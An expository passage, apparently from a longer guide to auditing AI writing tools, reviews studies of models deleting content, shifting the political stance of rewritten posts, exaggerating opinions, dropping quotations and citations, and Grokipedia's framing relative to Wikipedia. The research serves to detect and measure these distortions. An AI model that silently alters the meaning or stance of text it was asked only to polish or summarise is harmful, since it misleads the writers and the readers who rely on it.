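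By the end, three of the strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged or lost an average of 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was 50%. For every model, at least 80% of the total damage came from a few round trips that each lost ten percentage points or more. An auditor who tries a tool on a handful of documents can easily miss such failures. In a larger audit, one badly damaged document may account for a large share of the changes counted.

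Laban and colleagues separated deletion from corruption by counting items. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 70%, missing entries account for 10 points of the 30-point loss and errors in the remaining entries account for the other 20. Deletion explained 70–73% of the loss in two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second analysis, which sorted individual failures by type, deletion's share was 28–43% across models, so the shares depend on the method.

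The weaker models, like the scribes of the early papyri, omit text more often than they add it. The stronger models omit less text but change more of the wording, and someone has to read those changes to see whether they matter.

The study leaves out most rewriting for style, because an instruction such as "improve the writing" has no single instruction that would undo it. Its figures therefore help estimate how much content a model may damage over a long job, but they don't measure whether it would treat two sides of an argument differently.

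### Small changes over many rewrites

An ideological slant that is hard to detect in one rewrite can grow when a text passes through several AI tools. A company might polish a press release with one tool, a reporter might use another to turn it into an article, and a website might summarise the article with a third.

The formula for rewriting from Tsirtsis and colleagues shows how repeated passes can increase the net shift. If a share *m* of the distance from the neutral point remains after one pass, *m*ᵏ remains after *k* passes. In the earlier invented example, the tool moved every post a fifth of the way towards a neutral point of 0.70. After five passes, a post at 0.20 reaches 0.54, while a post at 0.80 falls only to 0.73. The average shift across the two posts grows from 0.04 after one pass to about 0.13 after five.

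Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains with older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Each model rewrote its own output 50 times. They fitted the same kind of straight line to the results and called the neutral point an attractor. Rude and hostile language disappeared quickly. Looser instructions, such as to take inspiration from a text, pulled texts towards the attractor more strongly than an instruction to rephrase them.

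Perez and colleagues also found that testing only one rewrite can rank models wrongly. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but by the ninth Llama's were much less toxic.

Changes also accumulate to some extent when newer models rewrite a text repeatedly. In Belem and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. But with scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite and later ones added little, so the formula's assumption that every pass closes the same share of the distance needs to be checked for each kind of text.

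Errors can also accumulate without any ideological bias. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead. By the fiftieth round the bus was receiving compensation, and by the hundredth a small car was. Someone who saw only the first and last versions might suspect an editor of trying to clear the driver's name.

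Tighter instructions and less randomness in word choice reduced these losses. But Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness made changes in certainty more common, so a setting that helps keep the facts intact may not preserve the author's caution. Readers are also an unreliable safeguard. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested people on texts that AI had retold 100 times in succession, and concludes that they may not notice what was filtered out, or may even prefer the result.

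### Separating baseline drift from ideology

An editing habit unrelated to politics can still produce a political lean. Suppose side A's drafts contain 40 hedges such as "may" and side B's contain 10, because A writes about uncertain health risks and B about jobs that already exist. A tool that removes half of all hedges makes 20 edits that strengthen A's claims and 5 that strengthen B's. An auditor will find that 80% of the changes favor A, with a z-score of 3.0, even though the tool treats every hedge alike.

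The loss of anecdotes can have a similar effect. In Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, people writing without AI argued more from personal experience, while heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. If residents describe their children's coughs and the power company cites emissions data, a tool that shifts text the same way will weaken the residents' posts more. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models also often remove references when improving scientific prose. A complaint that cites an inspection report by date would lose its best evidence if a model removed the citation.

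Informality can distort stance scores. A scoring program may rate an angry, slangy post as more extreme than a calm post with the same opinion. A formal rewrite of the angry post then looks like compression, even if it keeps the writer's position.

If these habits strengthen or weaken one side's case, the changes still count as ideological edits. To learn whether the tool is responding to a text's politics, the auditor can write a matching draft on a politically neutral topic for each political draft. The resident's complaint might become, "The city should of fixed the playground swings years ago, because they are injuring children who live nearby." A defence of the plant would become a defence of the swings, with similar length, tone and certainty.

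Suppose the tool weakens 30% of the claims in complaints about the plant and 12% of those in defences of it, a gap of 18 percentage points. If it also weakens 28% of the claims in complaints about the swings and 11% of those in defences of them, a gap of 17 points, then it weakens complaints more than defences in general, and only 1 point is specific to the plant. But if the figures for the swings are 14% and 12%, a gap of 2 points, then 16 of the 18 points are specific to the plant.

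The auditor should run both sets of drafts on the same version of the model, because an update can change the baseline. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 40 rewritten abstracts from each of two model versions. Some habits of wording and punctuation were specific to one version, while others, such as using "show" less often, were about equally common in both.

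Heavy rewriting also makes important changes harder to notice. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one commitment in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly" 1.5 percent to "exactly" 1.5 percent. Four AI judges assessed whether the meaning had survived. They saw each altered sentence twice, once in the otherwise unchanged passage and once in a passage that one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded around it. The rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. One judge rejected a change from "often" to "always" in the otherwise unchanged passage but approved it in the reworded one, calling it minor.

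Giving the judges a short checklist of changes to look for, in certainty, frequency and scope, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Kaliutau didn't try the checklist on fully reworded passages that kept the meaning, so the checklist may also lead judges to reject acceptable rewrites. An auditor can reduce the problem by collating first and asking about one pair of readings at a time, but this isn't a complete solution, because one of the four judges approved 34 of 76 altered passages even without the rewording.

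## Controlled experiments on political rewriting

In 2026 Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models rewrite texts from both sides of 13 contested topics, and found that the models mostly shifted them in the same directions. Other experiments, on drafting and summarising, partly agree with these findings and partly contradict them.

### How the rewriting experiment worked

The texts came from two collections that people had already labelled by stance. One holds Twitter posts from 2016 on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other holds single sentences from the web that argue about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms.

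The models had to improve the Twitter posts and turn the arguments into new posts. The first task imitates a LinkedIn feature that rewrote users' posts for more than two years before the company withdrew it in 2026. The system prompt told the models to make posts "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Eight of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the ninth is OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The researchers discarded refusals. These were below 2% for every model except gpt-oss-20b, which refused 8.9% of the requests to improve a post.

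Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Each classifier converts the text into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of texts labelled as supporting the topic and the average of those labelled as opposing it. The closer the text is to the supporting average, the higher its score. The final score is a weighted average of the five scores, with more weight given to classifiers that did better on 40 test texts per topic. It agreed with the human labels for 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the arguments.

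For each topic, the researchers sampled up to 200 posts from each side, using only posts that the classifiers had placed on the correct side. They subtracted each original's score from its rewrite's score and fitted a regression:

shift = average shift + effect of the original's side + effect of the particular post + effect of the request's wording

The last two terms are random effects, so this is a mixed-effects regression. They stop fifteen rewrites of one unusual post from counting as evidence from fifteen posts. The first term, the intercept, is the net shift, and the effect of the original's side measures the compression.

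### Which way the rewrites moved

Google's gemma-3-12b moved the Twitter posts towards support on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition. All six shifts were statistically distinguishable from zero. The other models gave broadly similar results, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift. Wachter and colleagues summarise the pattern as a push towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

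The rates at which rewrites switched sides give a sense of the size of the effect. These are the rates for gpt-5.6-luna and for Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model that reversed posts especially often:

| Topic | gpt-5.6-luna: against to for | gpt-5.6-luna: for to against | Ministral-3-8B: against to for | Ministral-3-8B: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 59.4% | 1.2% |
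| Gun control | 20.8% | 0.6% | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 14.8% | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Nuclear energy | 10.8% | 1.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 5.6% | 0.9% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2.3% | 0.5% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Donald Trump | 3.6% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| Cloning | 4.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 19.3% |
| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 23.1% |

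The two models reverse posts at different rates, but in the same direction for every topic except atheism. A larger model isn't necessarily safer, since Qwen3-32B reversed 35.7% of the posts against feminism, while the smaller Qwen3-8B reversed 30.0%.

Many of these shifts favor positions that Americans associate with the left, but a left-wing bias doesn't explain all of them. Both models turned criticism of Trump into support somewhat more often than the reverse, and both favored nuclear energy.

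A tendency to make posts more positive might explain more of the pattern. People who write against feminism, Clinton or Trump are usually complaining about something, and a rewrite that removes the hostility may also remove the opposition. With atheism, however, the supporters are often the ones attacking something. One atheist wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", and gemma-3-12b returned a post saying that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". If this explanation is right, the shifts are partly baseline drift, and their direction depends on which side of a dispute is complaining. The experiment can't settle this because it included no matching drafts on neutral topics.

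The researchers also compared the shifts with the opinions the models state directly. They had each model complete sentences such as "Regarding feminism, I believe that" and scored the results with the same classifiers. Stated opinions and shifts had a correlation of .41, so the opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts. Atheism is again an exception, because the models' statements favored it while their edits tended to go against it, so an auditor who relied on stated opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

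The .41 correlation is itself uncertain. The published plot has 30 points, from five models on six topics, but the models behave so similarly that the points are close to six topics measured five times. With only six independent points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 40% of the time. Using the same classifiers to measure the stated opinion and the shift could also create some correlation, since an error on one topic would affect both.

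### One rewrite collated by hand

One of the posts in the atheism set quotes the Ten Commandments. The human labellers had marked it as against atheism, and Ministral-3-8B's rewrite lowered its score from 0.242 to 0.065, a shift of 0.18 towards opposition. Leaving out the emoji, the collation looks like this:

| Original | Rewrite | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| "Exo.20.13-15" | (nothing) | omission |
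| (nothing) | "Life's rules aren't here to scare us—God's law protects us." | addition |
| (nothing) | "Today's reminder" | addition |
| "Do not commit murder" | "No murder" | substitution |
| "DO NOT COMMIT ADULTERY" | (nothing) | omission |
| "Do not steal" | "No theft" | substitution |
| (nothing) | "Protect others and yourself. Stay blessed!" | addition |

The model deleted the one commandment that the writer had put in capital letters. If the post was meant as a rebuke to adulterers, the rewrite omits its point. The score does not show this. It probably fell because the model added phrases such as "God's law" and "Stay blessed", which make the post sound more religious, although neither version mentions atheism.

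Other rewrites show the opposite problem, where the score reflects a change that a collation would miss. A post with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax" mocked the news of ice cracking in summer as "SO ALARMING". The same model's version reads "Alarming—our climate's under pressure" and ends with "#ClimateAction". The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974, but a collation program that ignores capitalization would match "ALARMING" with "Alarming" and report no change, although the first is sarcastic and the second sincere.

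### Whether the measurement could create the shift

The classifiers' scores measure confidence about which side a post takes, not how strongly the post takes it. One supporter asked Clinton's campaign to stop emailing, said they loved her, and added a hashtag about still voting for her. Qwen3-32B's rewrite includes "Can't wait to vote for you", and the score rises from 0.718 to 0.984. The writer intends to vote for Clinton in both versions, but the rewrite is more enthusiastic and easier to classify.

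Balanced samples remove part of this problem. If rewriting clarifies both sides' posts equally, the supporters' scores rise, the opponents' scores fall by the same amount, and the average doesn't move. But if supporters of a topic write more vaguely than its opponents, clearer wording can raise their scores more than it lowers the opponents', and the average will rise without any bias. Clearer wording can't explain the reversals, because a clearer version of a post against feminism should still be against feminism.

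The main analysis excludes those reversals, which removes about 59% of Ministral-3-8B's rewrites of opposing posts on feminism. Tsirtsis and colleagues report similar results when they include the reversals.

A classifier biased toward one side is harder to rule out. If supporters of feminism in the dataset wrote more polished posts than opponents did, the classifiers might treat polish as a sign of support and add, say, 0.05 to the score of every rewrite. Both sides would then appear to move by +0.05, and a balanced sample would not cancel the error.

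To check their scores, the researchers varied the prefix in gemma-3-12b's system prompt across seven settings, from "You strongly support conservative views" through no prefix to "You strongly support liberal views". As expected, more liberal prefixes made the rewrites more favorable to Clinton and less favorable to Trump, while more conservative prefixes weakened and even reversed the shift in favor of abortion.

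This shows that the score responds to real changes in slant, but not that its zero point is correct. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will still show a higher weight when someone picks up a suitcase. Testing the zero point would require rewrites known to preserve the writer's stance, such as careful paraphrases by people. The researchers did test the classifiers across the two collections on abortion and found little loss of accuracy, but people wrote the texts in both.

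The classifiers' error rates suggest that the reversals on marijuana legalisation and the death penalty are the most reliable. The classifiers mislabelled only about 7% of the human arguments on these topics, so they would have to mislabel AI prose much more often than human prose to account for Ministral-3-8B's reversal rates of 33% and 23%. On feminism and gun control they mislabelled 17–18% of the human texts, so more of those reversals could be classification errors. Some reversals are obvious, as when Llama-3.1-8B rewrote a post containing "#AbortionIsMurder" and ended it with "#ProChoice". But the researchers chose which examples to print, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Blind ratings of a random sample would, and the researchers themselves suggest involving human participants.

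### Stronger and milder opinions

Röttger and colleagues had more than 10,000 British adults rate opinion paragraphs without knowing that AI had produced some of them. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry. These distortions were about half as large when the model worked from a full paragraph as when it worked from only the writer's numerical rating.

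In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, but the increase in extremity only fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. They then generated several versions and used models trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance, which cut the increase to 3.4 points. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 59% to 49%, perhaps because the chosen versions also made the writers seem less confident and less clear.

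Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, found an even stronger tendency towards extremes when models draft from a stated position. They gave nine models 112 debate propositions and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Each model wrote a short argument, and a fresh session of the same model then had to identify the stance. With GPT-5.4, the fresh session correctly identified "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "agree" only 14.7% of the time. It classified about 82% of the moderate positions as the strong position on the same side.

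The AI reader caused some of this drift. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether humanity should abandon AI. When the model's task was to disagree moderately, most of the human readers saw no exaggeration, but the AI reader consistently reported strong disagreement. When its task was to agree that AI should be abandoned, the human majority judged that all 20 arguments disagreed, so the drift in those cases came from the writing. The check covers only one proposition, on which an AI model may be unusual, but it is still a good reason not to rely on AI readers alone to measure how strong an opinion is.

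AI news summaries, by contrast, tend to reduce political slant. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, the summaries were less slanted than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and they stayed neutral for about 95% of neutral articles. They also toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it.

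The difference probably comes from the task, since a paragraph defending an opinion is meant to persuade and a news summary is meant to report. In the rewrite of the resident's complaint, "may be affecting nearby residents" sounds like a news summary, but asking for a more engaging post might have produced something stronger than she wrote. An auditor therefore has to test the requests that users actually make.

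The experiments had more consistent results for emotion than for opinion, since both the British paragraphs and the browser summaries became less angry. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Reddit, where political positions moved further apart after the release of ChatGPT while the tone became milder. However, that study was observational and did not control who used ChatGPT.

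### Conflicting results on left and right

A paragraph can become more extreme on either side, so most of these results don't indicate a left-wing or right-wing lean. The experiments that do measure political lean have produced conflicting results.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers to guess authors' political affiliation from their writing. After GPT-3.5, Gemini or Llama 3 had rewritten the texts, the classifiers mistook Republicans for Democrats much more often, an effect of 1.35 standard deviations. But the classifiers were predicting the writer's affiliation rather than the political position of the text. If the Democrats in the sample wrote more formally, any formal rewrite would look more Democratic, even if it kept every opinion intact.

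*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports the opposite lean for some of the same model families. The researchers had models summarize equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles, presented in random order, and then classified the summaries. Between 50% and 56% of the Llama-3 models' output leaned right, and the larger Gemma-3 models leaned further right than the smallest one. In the experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models from both families favored feminism. The two findings are compatible, because a model can soften attacks on feminism in one task and give more space to right-wing coverage in another. The summary study's benchmark is debatable. The researchers expected an unbiased model to produce equal shares of left-wing, centrist and right-wing summaries, but a fair summary of a balanced set of articles might well be centrist every time.

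With summaries, it also matters whether the model omits a speaker or misstates their views. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) calls the first fault inclusion bias and the second hallucination bias. It notes that a summary may neglect speakers because of when they spoke, regardless of what they said. If one party always speaks last, an auditor could mistake an effect of speaking order for political bias. Shuffling the speeches and running the model again would distinguish the two.

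In the browser study, the summaries toned down, on average, 41.2% of the articles favorable to Republicans and 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Someone who read every summary would see Republicans treated somewhat better than in the original articles, although the treatment looks unfair to them when judged by these rates. The sample contained 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and only 835 favorable ones, so the summaries softened about 950 hostile articles and about 340 favorable ones.

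The rates are better for judging whether the tool treats similar articles alike, and the counts for judging its effect on readers. But even the rates can mislead, because the two groups of articles may differ in more than their stance. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may simply reflect how the source articles express support and hostility. For instance, a summary can easily drop a reporter's passing compliment to a senator, while an article about a scandal remains unfavorable in any accurate summary. Even so, Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, and neither of the other browsers showed such a gap on the same articles.

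### How readers respond to reworded text

Changes like these can affect what readers think. Röttger and colleagues asked nearly 8,000 people how much they agreed with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further than the human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no clear advantage when it had changed this only a little.

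The researchers didn't assign the amount of distortion at random, so their results don't show that distortion makes writing persuasive. They also found that AI changed the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, which means the heavily distorted paragraphs may have been compared with weaker human versions.

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to slant news articles and studied how readers reacted. They produced four kinds of article, combining a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided framing, and showed each kind to 45 Americans. Another 45 read the original article. Extreme language provoked more negative emotions and lowered trust. Readers also saw articles that covered both sides in extreme language as more biased, which fits the *hostile media effect*, the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage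 as slanted against them. Telling readers that a language model had modified the article slightly increased their trust.

The paper is unclear about whether tone or framing mattered more. Its abstract stresses the harm done by extreme language, while its introduction describes the effect of tone as minimal and the effect of framing as more substantial. The groups of 45 are also small. A comparison between two of them will reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed readers' reactions to subtler changes.

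The models also made changes the researchers hadn't asked for. They dropped the quotations from some articles, including one from a Florida emergency manager preparing for a disaster without federal help. Readers may have trusted those articles less because they lacked quotations, not because of their tone or framing. Collating each rewrite with its original would have revealed the missing quotations before anyone took part.

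## Studies of Grokipedia and of X's "Explain this post"

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the drafts and ran the models themselves. With Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, they can study what a model does in a product that the public reads. xAI, Elon Musk's company, launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk describes as politically biased. Grokipedia suits collation unusually well because many early articles derive from Wikipedia and anyone can read both versions. Wikipedia also keeps its old revisions, so an auditor can look for the one that Grok used.

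### Copied and rewritten articles

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, almost all of Grokipedia, within three days of its launch. About 56% of the articles ended with a notice that the content came from Wikipedia. The researchers split each article into overlapping chunks, converted these into embeddings and compared them with the corresponding Wikipedia article. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others.

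An article without the notice may still be copied from Wikipedia. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia power station in India had no notice, but it matched Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Two writers could make that mistake independently, but probably not in the middle of identical sentences. Grok can also edit pages that have the notice, and those pages have a public log of its edits. That log is the closest thing to a ready-made list of variants, but Triedman and Mantzarlis could not download it on their first attempt and left it for later work.

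Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, nevertheless treated every page with the notice as unchanged and every page without it as rewritten. They concluded that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and frequent editing disputes, but their data show only that such pages were more likely to lack the notice.

Similarity scores are also a poor measure of framing because, as Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge, an embedding can miss a single word that changes how an event looks. The scores are more useful for finding articles to collate. Grokipedia's articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73, against 0.82 for other articles. Of the articles on controversial subjects, 93% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of all articles.

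One of the less similar articles is about the British politician Keir Starmer. Both versions give the dates of his term as Director of Public Prosecutions, but Grokipedia adds that his tenure "drew criticism for low prosecution rates in child sexual exploitation cases". Both report his landslide election victory in 2024, but Grokipedia adds that his party won it with only 33.7% of the vote. The unfavorable material in these passages consists of additions. The researchers picked such examples from the less similar articles and don't claim that they are typical.

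These examples are best collated from saved copies of the pages, because the paper prints some passages in two forms. In the main text, Grokipedia's article on American media bias describes an "empirically observed" left-liberal slant that "arises from" imbalance among journalists. The appendix omits "empirically observed" and has "attributed to" instead of "arises from", which makes the claim more cautious. The appendix also has the power station "Commissioned in 1996", without the mistake that appears in the main text. An auditor working from the appendix would misjudge both passages.

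### Sources and framing

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on subjects from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. The Grokipedia articles fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia in meaning and style and the other very different. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) puts about a third in the first group and two thirds in the second. In the second group, Grokipedia's most-cited news outlets leaned further right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on history and religion and on literature and art.

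Grokipedia also gave fewer references per word, but its articles were much longer, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found that they cited about twice as many sources each. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. That standard naturally suits Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though not on this study. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. Sites with good scores made up 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations and 27.4% of Wikipedia's.

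The studies disagree about how much Grokipedia relies on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles from September 2026 and found that Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic work than Wikipedia did. They classified each cited work rather than the website hosting it, so a scholarly book linked through Google Books counted as academic. This difference in method may explain the conflict, although Grokipedia had also changed between the studies.

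Evidence on framing is more limited. In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to place six pairs of articles on a left–right scale. According to the summary in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), the framing in both encyclopedias mostly leaned left, but Grokipedia's was modestly and consistently further right. Six pairs are too few to support a conclusion about a whole encyclopedia.

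Hadad and colleagues used a small language model to classify each sentence in the opening sections of 374 pairs of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories by whether it praised someone or something and whether it dwelt on conflict. The paper's introduction reports "more conflict-oriented and moralized framing" in Grokipedia, but its results differ. Scores for the two encyclopedias were moderately correlated, at 0.41 to 0.65, and the pages that stood out, including those on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, had more praise and less conflict in Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues describe this as a finding about articles on American politics in general. The results support only the narrower claim that a few prominent figures, mostly on the right, had kinder opening sections in Grokipedia.

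Even that claim is uncertain. In an opening section of ten sentences, reclassifying one sentence moves the score by ten percentage points, so some pages will stand out by chance. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia resembles Wikipedia less as an article goes on. Hadad and colleagues examined only the openings, so they may have missed the larger differences.

### Four AI judges and 1,394 politicians

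Vlahos and colleagues had four AI judges read whole articles about 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4 each rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician (−2) to "strongly biased in favor" (+2), with 0 for neutral.

Across all four, 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7% of those for Wikipedia indicated bias in one direction or the other. These are averages of very different opinions:

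| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. Without Claude, the share of biased ratings would fall to 23.7% for Grokipedia and 17.9% for Wikipedia, and the gap between them would shrink from 9.2 points to 5.8. The share of biased ratings therefore depends mostly on how strict the judges are. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more reliable, since all four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral.

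The four judges' ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time, but all four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. They agreed exactly on 14.2% of Grokipedia's articles and 33.7% of Wikipedia's. Those figures are only about a percentage point below the shares of articles that Claude rated neutral, so the judges seem to have agreed almost exclusively on articles in which even Claude found no bias.

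The four models' ratings are also not independent, because the models learn from overlapping text, much of it from Wikipedia, and may all prefer its style. Vlahos and colleagues argue that the bias must lie in the articles because Grok itself rated Grokipedia as less neutral. That rating makes simple favoritism by Grok unlikely, but all four models could still share a preference. Because the researchers adapted their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy, they repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition, and 86% stayed the same. They have not yet compared the models' ratings with those of human readers.

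To find out whom each encyclopedia favors, they matched the politicians to experts' ratings of their parties on nine scales, including economic policy, immigration and gay rights. They then estimated how the judges' ratings varied with each position. For economic policy, their coefficients imply the following average ratings, where one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average party and the other eight positions are average:

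| Politician's party on economic policy | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation to the left | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Average | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| One standard deviation to the right | +0.41 | +0.02 |

Wikipedia's treatment of politicians hardly varied with their party's economic position, whereas Grokipedia's became steadily more favorable the further right the party was. Politicians from parties that support gay rights received more favorable ratings than other politicians on Wikipedia, and less favorable ones on Grokipedia. The party scores don't capture differences between members of the same party.

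### The DeWine sentences

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) asked whether the author of a biography sounds conservative or liberal, which is a different question from whether the biography flatters its subject. Their opening example concerns Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a strict abortion law in 2019. With Wikipedia's sentence as the original, the collation looks like this:

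| Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "A longstanding pro-life advocate" | addition |
| "In April 2019" at the start | "in April 2019" after the law's name | move |
| "Heartbeat Bill", in quotation marks | Ohio Heartbeat Bill, without them | addition and omission |
| "after a fetal heartbeat is detected" | "upon detection of a fetal heartbeat" | substitution |
| (nothing) | "typically around six weeks of pregnancy" | addition |

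The classifier Political DEBATE estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. The new opening phrase is the most likely reason. "Pro-life" is what opponents of abortion call themselves, and a writer on the other side might have written "anti-abortion". But the phrase also states a fact about DeWine that his critics would accept. Removing the quotation marks makes the law's name look less open to dispute, while the detail about six weeks could help the law's opponents, who often stress how early that is.

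The classifier reduces all this to one number, which implies more certainty than most readers would have. Adding Grokipedia's changes to Wikipedia's sentence one at a time would show which words affect that number. Readers would still have to decide whether Grokipedia is endorsing DeWine's view with those words or only reporting it.

The effect on the whole biography is much smaller. Koch and Posztos score each sentence and define a biography's *lean* as the average probability that the author supports conservatives minus the average probability that the author supports liberals. DeWine's lean is 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia. Switching about one sentence in eight from certainly not conservative to certainly conservative would produce the same increase of 0.126.

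DeWine is typical. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version leaned further right for 89% of 572 Republicans, and the average shift was also 0.126. For 590 Democrats, the average shift was 0.001, and 53% moved right. Across all 98,013 biographies the researchers could match, most of them not of American politicians, the average shift was 0.002. This baseline drift is too small for Grokipedia to have a general habit of making biographies sound conservative.

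Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats scored about 0.04 higher than Wikipedia's for both conservative and liberal authorship, so the two increases cancelled out in the average. In a simpler test that counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans contained more of these phrases than Wikipedia's, but its biographies of Democrats did not.

### Leaning right and stretching the spectrum

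Koch and Posztos repeated the comparison on 8 November 2026 with more politicians. For 1,022 of them, they had an ideology score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. Lean rose with this score by 0.437 per unit on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia, a ratio of 2.08. The difference between the encyclopedias follows a straight line:

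shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A politician at −0.30 has no expected shift. Politicians to the left of that point move further left on average, and those to the right of it move right. Democrats lie on both sides, so their average shift is close to zero.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favoring a party, but their equation also shows a lean to the right. It predicts a shift of +0.18 for a conservative at +0.5 and −0.05 for a liberal at −0.5. In the terms used earlier for AI rewriting, the net shift is +0.07 and the compression is −0.11, where a negative value means stretching. The two findings are compatible because Grokipedia amplifies both sides around a point left of centre. O'Neill thought the scribes behind Codex Bezae similarly amplified what they found in Acts.

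The stretching is the more secure finding. A score of zero doesn't mean a politician is neutral. If every Wikipedia biography leaned slightly left by the same amount, part of the 0.067 would be a correction, but the ratio of the slopes would not change. That ratio also stayed between 1.94 and 2.33 within each party, in the February data, and among the pairs of articles closest in length.

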